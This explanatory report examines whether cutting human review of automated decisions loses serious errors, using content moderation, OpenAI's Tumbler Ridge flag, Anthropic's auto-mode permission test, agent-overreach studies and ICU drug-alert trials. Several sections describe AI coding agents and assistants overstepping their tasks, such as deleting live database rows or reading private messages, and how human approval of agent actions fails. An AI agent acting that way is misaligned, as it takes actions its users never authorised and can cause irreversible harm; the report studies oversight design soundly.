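# Whether reducing human review of automated decisions weakens the capacity to catch serious errors

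## How human review of automated decisions works

In human review of automated decisions, people check some of the cases that a computer system has scored, sorted or settled. Social media companies review posts and accounts, hospitals review scans, and software companies review the actions of AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run code for a user. Review usually begins when the automated system flags a case that may need attention. In many of these settings, most flags are false alarms, so managers ask whether reviewers could do other work, and whether serious errors would be missed more often if they did.

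### The path of a flag

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the same user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The letters and press reports that followed provide an unusually full public record of the flag.

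The process starts with automated detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that estimate whether a case belongs to some category), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. A classifier usually produces a score. The system flags cases that score above a threshold set by the company, and the rest pass without anyone looking at them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses separate systems to assess posts and act on them. One model estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that other software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. Engineers can therefore change how many cases people see without changing the model.

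Cases that need human review go into a queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), each reviewer has their own queue, and the company routes posts to people who know the language and the subject. Software ranks the posts by severity, virality (how quickly people are sharing them) and how likely they are to break the rules (Meta, 2024). At OpenAI, the reviewer reads the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismisses the case, acts on it or escalates it for closer review.

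O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review of the Tumbler Ridge account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Reviewers had to judge whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. They found a breach, and OpenAI closed the account. The company saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer the case to the police. People other than the reviewers also took part in that decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some urged senior management to contact the police, but management declined.

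According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), reviewers mark which policy a post broke, and the company uses those labels to improve the algorithms that search for harmful content. OpenAI says, less specifically, that it strengthens its models, detection methods and escalation criteria in response to observed usage. The main change O'Leary reported was to the criteria for calling the police, which OpenAI had begun to revise with outside experts several months before her letter. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral, and she wrote that the company would refer the same account if it came up today. She also disclosed a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who come back.

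Parts of this history are in dispute. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* reports that families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits, and the French-language article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia filed its own in September 2026. O'Leary was writing for a company under pressure, and the Journal's account of the internal debate comes from inside sources. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

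### Why a rare harm produces mostly false positives

A false positive is a flag on a harmless case. A serious error is a wrong decision, however rare, whose harm is large or hard to reverse. Examples include taking no action on a dangerous account, sending home a patient who has a tumour, and letting a program delete a company's records. A miss is a serious error that the system, the reviewer or both let through.

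False positives can also become serious errors when somebody acts on them. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalled parents who came under suspicion for a photograph of their child in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. A reviewer can dismiss a false positive in a few minutes, before anyone sends police to a family's door. OpenAI gave the distress such a visit can cause as a reason for restraint.

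The proportion of flags that are false depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the cases examined that are serious errors, or would be if nobody stepped in. Suppose a system examines one million cases, flags 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which would be very good performance for most tasks.

| Prevalence | Harmful cases | Correctly flagged | Missed by the system | False positives | Share of flags that are false |
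|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 99% |

The system is equally accurate in every row, and only the prevalence of harmful cases changes. If *p* is the prevalence, *d* is the share of harmful cases that the system flags and *f* is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, nearly all the cases are harmless, so the number of mistaken flags stays close to 10,000 while correct flags become fewer. To get even half its flags right at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the system would have to cut its mistaken flags from one harmless case in 100 to about one in 10,000.

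A reviewer who dismisses nearly every alert may be checking the output of an excellent system, but in some queues reviewers confirm most alerts. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse, and El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reported that reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of its alerts as new abuse material in tests on real traffic. The share of alerts that reviewers confirm depends on how common the material is among the items screened and where the alert threshold is set. An organisation has to measure that share before deciding that its reviewers are wasting their time.

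A classifier can also miss many abuse images even when most of its flags are correct. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examines the performance figures OpenAI published for the same classifier. Its main signal flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, the signal would miss more than a third of the abuse images in that group. Reviewers who see only flagged images could not discover these misses.

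### Four ways of reducing review

"Less human review" can mean at least four different changes.

When an organisation raises the flagging threshold, reviewers stop seeing cases that score between the old threshold and the new one. The harm depends on how many of those cases contain serious errors. Meta illustrates the difficulty with three nearly identical images. The first shows a misleading headline about public health, the second is a screenshot of the first, and in the third, two small wording changes make the headline accurate. Overly cautious enforcement misses the screenshot, but if enforcement is too aggressive, it removes the accurate version along with millions of other harmless posts.

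OpenAI has moved its own threshold for calling the police in the other direction. Mint, again citing the Journal, put its earlier referrals at roughly 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported more than 200 in a single quarter and noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Leyton-Brown had predicted that stricter reporting would wrongly flag more users. The count alone does not show whether he was right, because the extra referrals could be real dangers, false positives or a mixture.

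Adding an automated second check works differently, because it brings new information to cases that have already been flagged. In the table's row for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, reviewers face 10,980 flags. If a second model clears 90 per cent of the false positives and wrongly clears 2 per cent of the genuine flags, the queue shrinks by about four-fifths, to about 1,970 cases, nearly half of them genuine. But about 20 harmful cases no longer reach a person, in addition to the 10 that the first model missed, so automated misses triple. The effect on total misses depends on how many of those 20 cases a tired reviewer would have caught.

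Better sorting can reduce human review without letting more serious errors through. In OpenAI's early internal evaluations, its new image classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding roughly as many abusive ones as its existing system, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The classifier replaces the first check, and the figure is OpenAI's own, but the example shows why the size of a cut in review is a poor measure of how dangerous the cut is.

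Some organisations have two people judge the same case independently, as many breast screening programmes do with mammograms. If they used one reader instead, a person would still see every case, but the reviewer detection rate, the share of serious errors shown to reviewers that they recognise, would fall. If each reader recognises 80 per cent of these errors and their mistakes are unrelated, two readers together recognise 96 per cent. Real readers tend to miss the same hard cases, so the second reader usually adds less than this calculation suggests.

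Finally, an organisation can drop approval of individual actions. Some coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command. They may not flag the risky commands, since the user has been approving routine and risky ones alike. Without the prompt, a person may still read the log afterwards, but by then the command has run. This matters much more when the user can't undo the change, for example when the command has deleted a database that had no backup.

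### Four parts of the capacity to catch serious errors

"The capacity to catch serious errors" also needs taking apart, because an organisation can keep some of it and lose the rest.

A case must first reach a person. According to OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), dated a week later, includes only the weaker statement that staff "may review flagged content". Meta's software settles some user reports without a reviewer. The second Tumbler Ridge account did not reach a reviewer.

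The person then has to recognise the error, which takes attention and knowledge of the subject. OpenAI uses people for this step because automated systems may detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent. A reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence, or who has never handled a real case of that kind, may do no better than the software.

Recognizing an error helps only if someone has the authority and time to act on it. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* distinguishes formal from effective oversight on this basis. According to the article, the European Union's data protection law requires a reviewer with the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. At OpenAI in June 2025, some employees who thought the police should be told did not have the authority to decide, so more reviewers would not have helped them. OpenAI's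 later guidance for other developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, advises them to write down who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who can make the decisions. Meta moves fast-spreading posts up the review queue because harm continues while a case waits.

Finally, the organisation as a whole has to notice when the system gets worse. Users change their slang, offenders learn to evade detection, and an update can damage a model that used to work. Routine review gives engineers a steady supply of human judgments for measuring such changes, though only for the cases that people see. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises continuous monitoring of every deployed model, and testing before deployment against the decisions of the company's most experienced reviewers. Both depend on keeping some reviewers experienced. OpenAI missed the second account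 and learned of it from a name in the news.

Reducing review can affect each part of the process differently. Raising the threshold for review sends fewer cases to people and so produces fewer human judgments, but it may give reviewers more time for each remaining case. Replacing two readers with one does not change which cases reach a person, but it may make errors more likely to go unnoticed. Dropping approval prompts removes a person's chance to stop the action. A study that finds no loss in one part therefore does not show that the others are unaffected.

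### Redeployment and dismissal

An employer that reduces routine review must decide separately whether to dismiss the reviewers or move them to other oversight work, such as investigating difficult cases or checking decisions the machine made alone. Employers have good reason to describe both choices in the same language, but the staff cuts at Meta and TikTok show that the difference matters in practice.

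The argument for moving reviewers off routine flags assumes that those flags yield little and that the same people would catch more elsewhere. Meta has made this argument about its own reviewers. They used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly harmless, and the company says that better ranking lets them concentrate on severe, novel and complex cases. In 2026 it added that, in early tests, newer AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If Meta's own results hold, they support the assumption that people add little on that task, but they don't support the assumption that reviewers would catch more elsewhere unless the reviewers are actually moved to other work.

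An employer that dismisses its reviewers may still have a sound financial case, but it can no longer claim that the hours saved go into finding serious errors. It also has fewer people to call back if the system gets worse. Under Meta's 2026 plan, people remain in charge of high-risk decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also refers to strengthening a specialised team, but it does not say how many of its current reviewers will do that work.

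## The case for reviewing fewer routine flags

A second automated check shortens the reviewers' queue but also clears a few serious errors by mistake. The organisation catches more serious errors overall only if reviewers catch a larger share of those that remain in the queue. Simple arithmetic shows how much better they must do, but the evidence from coding agents and hospital software is mixed on whether they improve that much.

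### A worked example

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000,000 decisions a month and 200 of them are serious errors. The system flags 20,000 decisions for human review, including 160 of the serious errors. The other 40 never reach a person. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag, or 1,667 hours a month, which is the work of about ten full-time staff. If they detect 60 per cent of the serious errors they review, they catch 96.

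The organisation then adds a second filter, which clears 18,000 of the flags and passes on 2,000, of which 144 are serious errors. Reviewers can now spend 20 minutes on each flag, enough to read a customer's history or redo a calculation, and the queue still takes only 667 hours. If their detection rate rises to 85 per cent, they catch 122 of the 144 errors.

| | All flags reviewed | Filtered flags reviewed |
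|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious errors among them | 160 | 144 |
| Minutes per flag | 5 | 20 |
| Hours a month | 1,667 | 667 |
| Reviewer detection rate (assumed) | 60% | 85% |
| Serious errors caught | 96 | 122 |
| Serious errors missed | 104 | 78 |

The filter causes 16 new misses, but the reviewers make 42 fewer, so the organisation catches 26 more serious errors and has 1,000 hours to spare. A reviewer used to handle 96 flags in an eight-hour day, usually with no more than one serious error among them. That reviewer now handles 24 and can expect nearly two serious errors among them.

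The result depends on both detection rates, which are assumptions. If reviewers still recognised only 60 per cent of the serious errors in the shorter queue, they would catch 86, ten fewer than before. Their manager might not notice, because review hours would still fall by 60 per cent and the share of flags that reviewers confirm would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, which would look like a great improvement in efficiency.

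### The break-even rule

Let *S* be the number of serious errors among the original flags, *k* the share of them that the filter keeps, *d*₀ the old reviewer detection rate and *d*₁ the new one. Reviewers used to catch *S* × *d*₀ errors and now catch *S* × *k* × *d*₁. The change helps when the second number is larger, that is, when

*d*₁ > *d*₀ / *k*

In the example, 0.60 / 0.90 is 0.67, so the new detection rate must exceed 67 per cent. The 40 errors that the system never flagged do not affect the comparison, because nobody reviews them under either arrangement.

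Under the rule, if reviewers used to catch 60 per cent of serious errors and a filter keeps less than 60 per cent of them, even perfect reviewing cannot make up the loss. The case for reviewing fewer flags is strongest where reviewers currently catch few serious errors, because they need to improve less to offset what the filter drops. With a filter that keeps 90 per cent of serious errors, reviewers who used to catch 20 per cent would need to catch about 22 per cent of those that remain, while reviewers who used to catch 90 per cent would need to catch them all.

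An organisation with poor review could also try to improve it without a filter. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of the 20,000 flags and still detected 85 per cent of serious errors, they would catch 136, about 14 more than with the filter. That would take 6,667 hours a month. Each extra catch would take roughly 440 hours, which might be reasonable for an aircraft fault but far too much for a mistaken refund.

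How much reviewers have to improve also depends on which errors the filter drops. If they would have missed all 16 anyway, their 96 catches are all among the 144 errors that remain. They already recognise 67 per cent of those, so they catch as many errors as before. If they would have caught all 16, they recognise only 80 of the remaining 144, or 56 per cent, and have to gain 11 percentage points to catch 96 again. A filter is therefore much less harmful if it misses the same confusing cases as people do than if it misses cases any person would recognise.

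The rule gives every serious error equal weight. If the 16 dropped cases included the month's one irreversible disaster, 26 extra catches would hardly make up for it, so an organisation whose errors vary widely in severity should apply the rule to harm rather than to the number of cases.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Some of the most direct evidence that routine review can catch very little comes from coding agents. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for the user's permission by default before running commands or changing files. Each permission prompt worked as a crude flag. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts on most individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a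 safer route or asks the user. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

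The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Chance cannot explain a gap this large in a sample of this size. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. Both missed 110. Having a person approve every command in addition to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

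Testers also got worse during a session. They rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue probably explains the decline, but it accounts for only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The classifier caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. If it had passed these to a person for a decision instead of blocking them, that person would, by the break-even rule, have had to reject more than 15 per cent of them to match the old result of 13.6 per cent stopped. A fresh tester, who rejected 17 per cent, would have raised the share stopped only to about 15 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement in Anthropic's test therefore came from letting the machine decide. A shorter queue would not have brought these testers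 anywhere near the 85 per cent in the worked example. They would have needed more time, better information about each command or a stronger reason to care.

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from ordinary use. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, and the company infers that many users approve the prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. Anthropic accepts that most commands are harmless, and a flawless reviewer in the worked example would dismiss 99.2 per cent of the flags. A developer can also reject a plan because she prefers another design, not because she found an error. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable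 preference, because fatigue can also produce them.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For many users, the alternative to the classifier is therefore no review.

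The company also compared harm in real sessions. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. It had a model grade each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

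### Weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic was assessing its own product and had commercial reasons to want this result. Fewer interruptions let the agent work for longer, and the company says business customers in auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands, the testers and the measures. The figures may still be accurate, but no outside group has repeated the experiment on real developers.

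The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows which folders matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone late in the afternoon. Even if developers caught five times the testers' 13.6 per cent, they would catch 68 per cent, still below the classifier's 89 per cent. This comparison applies only to *clearly* dangerous commands, however. In the incidents that Anthropic describes from its own offices, the agent usually did something that looked like sensible problem-solving but went further than the user had meant, and the classifier did less well on a small set of these.

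The decline from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Placing the dangerous command at random would avoid this problem, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did so.

The comparison of flagged sessions is the weakest of the three. Nobody randomly assigned users to manual approval or auto mode, so the two groups may differ in skill, tasks and how much access they gave the agent. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flag a session when the classifier blocks something, auto mode will have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, and that alone will lower its percentage. Comparing harm across all sessions would avoid the flagging problem, but Anthropic does not give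 that comparison.

Anthropic does not claim that the classifier is better than a careful person, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on) themselves. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. The experiment is evidence about people who click through prompts, so an organisation has to find out whether its own reviewers resemble them.

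Independent evidence suggests that many people approve some automated actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

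The 64 per cent figure comes from volunteers describing their own habits, and it includes anyone who often approved even one kind of action without careful review. The share was lower for each kind taken separately, at 21 per cent for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files and 36 per cent for access to the internet and outside services. Many of these developers seem to ration their attention based on some sense of what is dangerous.

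### Interruptions as a form of supervision

People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reported that this happens more with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

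Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the system but have changed how they do it. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can intervene. This is a reasonable argument against mandatory approval, but the interruption rate doesn't show that these users catch serious errors.

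Anthropic could not calculate a detection rate because it did not know how many serious errors occurred, including those that nobody stopped. The common reasons it listed for interrupting the agent were also rather mundane. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented real damage, but the categories do not separate those from minor ones, such as a comment about a file name.

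The interruption rate can also rise without users becoming more watchful. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so her interruption rate rises even though her judgment has not changed. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

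A user who interrupts may also be reacting to damage already done, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a command that deletes a folder takes far less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns alone. That figure is no more informative about serious errors than the 9 per cent is, since most turns presumably need no intervention.

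The survey by Wu and colleagues is slightly more encouraging. In it, 34 per cent of the developers said they had stepped in when an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, and 65 per cent said they had done so because it had misunderstood the task. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did. Someone who approves automatically, keeps no log and looks away at the wrong moment may not learn of the error until its effects appear.

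### Fewer prompts in an experiment with ordinary users

The worked example assumes that people recognise a larger share of serious errors when they have fewer flags to judge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this assumption. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

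One group of people approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group reviewed only ten, because a model had already allowed eight harmless ones. Those ten included all seven actions that overstepped, so *k* was 1 and the filter would break even if the second group blocked the same share of them as the first. The second group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overstepping actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for the first group.

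Yan did not test that difference statistically, and with 44 people in one group and 34 in the other, it could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign of the improvement on which the argument depends. The second group, which had the shorter queue, did spend more time on each decision, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but the extra attention brought no visible gain in accuracy.

A third group wrote standing rules specifying which kinds of action the assistant could take, had to ask about or must never take. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40 per cent of the overstepping actions, a statistically significant difference from the first group. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and when it asked, they usually agreed. Protection can therefore weaken even when the number of prompts falls by two-fifths.

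However, the experiment was a mild test of the argument. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic observed after 50. Nothing was at stake, and few of the overstepping actions would count as serious errors. For example, more than four-fifths of the people in the first two groups let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Seven in every ten prompts in the filtered queue overstepped the task, a far higher share of real problems than most organisations could expect. Yan's results count against the idea that a shorter queue by itself makes people more discerning, but they provide little evidence about reviewers worn down by thousands of false positives.

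### Drug alerts in intensive care

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's record and displays an alert if, for example, it may interact badly with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many unhelpful alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 per cent, and overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook correct alerts.

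A high override rate alone doesn't prove that this has happened. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a medical review, puts the override rate for interaction alerts in intensive care at about 90 per cent, but 84 per cent of those overrides appear appropriate because the alerts were minor. If both figures applied to the same 100 alerts, doctors would act on ten, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. They would be right in most cases but would wrongly dismiss more alerts than they acted on.

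*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines one narrow type of alert, which warns that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent, far below the figures for alerts in general. The rate ranged from 4 per cent in emergency departments to 57 per cent in rheumatology. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients with a previous record of such painkillers and only about 4 per cent of the rest. A doctor may reason that a patient who has taken the drug without trouble can take it again. That could be a mistake in some cases, but shortening the queue would not correct it, because it does not come from failing to read the alert.

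The best evidence that fewer alerts can lead to better decisions is a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska, Dongelmans and colleagues (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, 2024) restricted drug interaction alerts to combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the units start with the old system and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. Researchers can then compare each unit before and after its switch, and compare units that have switched with those that have not, which helps to separate the effect of the change from any general trend.

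The trial included 9,887 patients. After the change, doctors gave 12 per cent fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between units and patients. When doctors could not avoid such a combination, they more often monitored the patient properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

This trial is stronger evidence than Anthropic's that people do better with fewer flags. The researchers assigned the change at random, the doctors were treating their own patients, and the main outcome was the drugs patients received rather than the buttons doctors clicked. People still made the final decision, so the improvement came from their choices and not from a machine overruling them. Dangerous combinations that went ahead fell by 12 per cent in the trial, about half the 25 per cent fall in missed serious errors in the worked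 example.

However, the trial's main outcome counted only combinations on the researchers' own high-risk list, the same list for which the new system showed alerts. If a silenced alert had concerned a combination that later harmed a patient, the 12 per cent figure would not have included that harm. Applying the break-even rule to the main result therefore means assuming that the filter keeps every serious error. The shorter stays offer some reassurance, since widespread harm from silenced alerts would probably have lengthened them.

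The assumption is plausible for drug interactions, because pharmacologists have studied many of the combinations and can say in advance which are dangerous. A company that filters fraud reports or a coding agent's actions has no comparable list. It has to estimate *k* from cases whose true outcome is known, including cases that the filter would have cleared.

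## How cases are divided between machine and human

Triage means sorting cases into those a machine decides alone and those a person reviews. The filter in the monthly worked example was a simple form of triage, assumed to keep 90 per cent of the flagged serious errors. How many a real filter keeps depends on what it sorts by. The machine's uncertainty is the easiest criterion to use, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do or whether a reviewer would correct it.

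### The triage rule

The system first gives each case a score. The organisation uses past cases with known outcomes to work out how often the machine is wrong at each score and how often human reviewers are wrong on similar cases. It then estimates how much harm a wrong decision would do, and assigns reviewers to the cases where their time prevents the most harm.

Let *e* be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, *h* the harm if it is, *r* the chance that a reviewer corrects it and *c* the cost of the review, including any harm from the delay. A person should review the case when

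*e* × *h* × *r* > *c*

Suppose a finance department's software is about to approve a $500 refund and a $1,000,000 transfer to a supplier. The refund has a 40 per cent chance of being a mistake and the transfer a 1 per cent chance. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of the errors in the payments they review, and each review costs $30.

| | Transfer | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 1% | 40% |
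| Harm if wrong | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $200 |
| Harm a review prevents, on average | $6,000 | $120 |
| Cost of review | $30 | $30 |

A manager who sorts cases only by the probability of error sends the refund to a reviewer before the transfer, although reviewing the transfer prevents fifty times as much expected harm. Sorting only by the harm an error would cause doesn't work either. If the transfer had a one in ten million chance of being wrong, its expected harm would be ten cents, which wouldn't justify a $30 review.

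Both cases in the table pass the test, so people would review both if there were enough staff. When time is short, reviewers should start with the cases where they prevent the most harm per minute. If the transfer takes two hours to check and the refund takes five minutes, each minute of review prevents $50 of harm on the transfer and $24 on the refund.

The rule also gives the share of errors a reviewer must correct for a review to be worth its cost. At $30 a review, checking the refund is worthwhile only if the reviewer corrects more than 15 per cent of such errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, which would be just below that threshold. Checking the transfer would be worthwhile even if the reviewer corrected only one such error in 300.

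Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and a modest mistake can change the ranking. When cases are ranked per minute of review, the transfer comes first only if its chance of error is above about 0.5 per cent. At $30 a review, it would still be worth checking at any chance of error above 1 in 20,000. A gross underestimate does more damage, because if the software puts the chance at one in a million, the expected harm is calculated as $1 and no one checks the transfer, whatever the real risk.

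*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental monitoring, shows how much depends on *h*. As the assumed cost of a miss increased, the share of cases sent to a person rose from 1.7 per cent to 44 per cent, then levelled off. When that cost was low, using review cost slightly more than leaving everything to the machine. When it was doubled, review cut the system's total cost by 19 per cent, and when it was twenty times as high, by 78 per cent. At the study's main setting, however, its method cost more than Chow's rule, a much older rule for when a model should hand over a case.

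Few organisations can put a dollar value on every mistake, but rough weights can serve much of the same purpose. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that decide which permissions an AI agent gets for a task, and counted each wrongly granted permission three times if it was highly sensitive. With one classifier, a single permission, to read databases, accounted for 34 per cent of the weighted total of wrongly granted permissions. The same classifier withheld a permission the agent needed in 21 per cent of tasks, compared with 11 per cent for a model that granted permissions more freely.

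### Comparing human error with machine error

Reviewers who judge each case afresh will sometimes overturn correct decisions, which the rule assumes they never do. Suppose the machine is wrong on 1 per cent of 10,000 cases and a reviewer is wrong on 5 per cent. The reviewer corrects 95 of the machine's 100 errors but turns 495 of its 9,900 correct decisions into new errors, which raises the total from 100 to 500. Unless the new errors are trivial, the machine should decide these cases without review.

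Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, gave an early formal account of triage that allows for this. They asked which cases a machine should handle alone and how to spread a limited amount of human effort over the rest. If *g*(*x*) is the machine's error on case *x*, and *f*(*x*, *k*) is the human error after *k* units of effort (for example, after *k* doctors have looked at it), the aim is to minimise

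Σ *g*(*x*) over the machine's cases + Σ *f*(*x*, *k*) over the human cases

without exceeding the total effort available. In practice they ranked cases by predicted human error minus predicted machine error. The machine takes the cases at the top of that list, where people do worst by comparison, and people share their time equally among the others.

The researchers tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A neural network estimated whether each patient needed a specialist. Two smaller networks predicted where the main network would err and where doctors would disagree. The researchers treated the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion as the correct answer.

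Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5 per cent of images and the network on about 4 per cent. The best division of images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5 per cent. Doctors were more reliable than the network on about 5 per cent of images, which a comparison of average error rates would miss. Triage also freed doctors to give second opinions. If doctors have time to review every image once, giving half the images to the network lets two doctors review each of the rest.

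The network made no errors on the 44 per cent of images that looked safest to automate. Sorting the images by the network's own uncertainty, without predicting human error, still identified an error-free 35 per cent. This is good evidence that some groups of cases need little routine review, although a group with no errors in a test may still have errors in use. When Raghu and colleagues repeated the exercise on images with less reliable grades, one of three runs had two errors in the supposedly safest tenth. Those two errors cut the error-free share from 24 per cent to 10 per cent.

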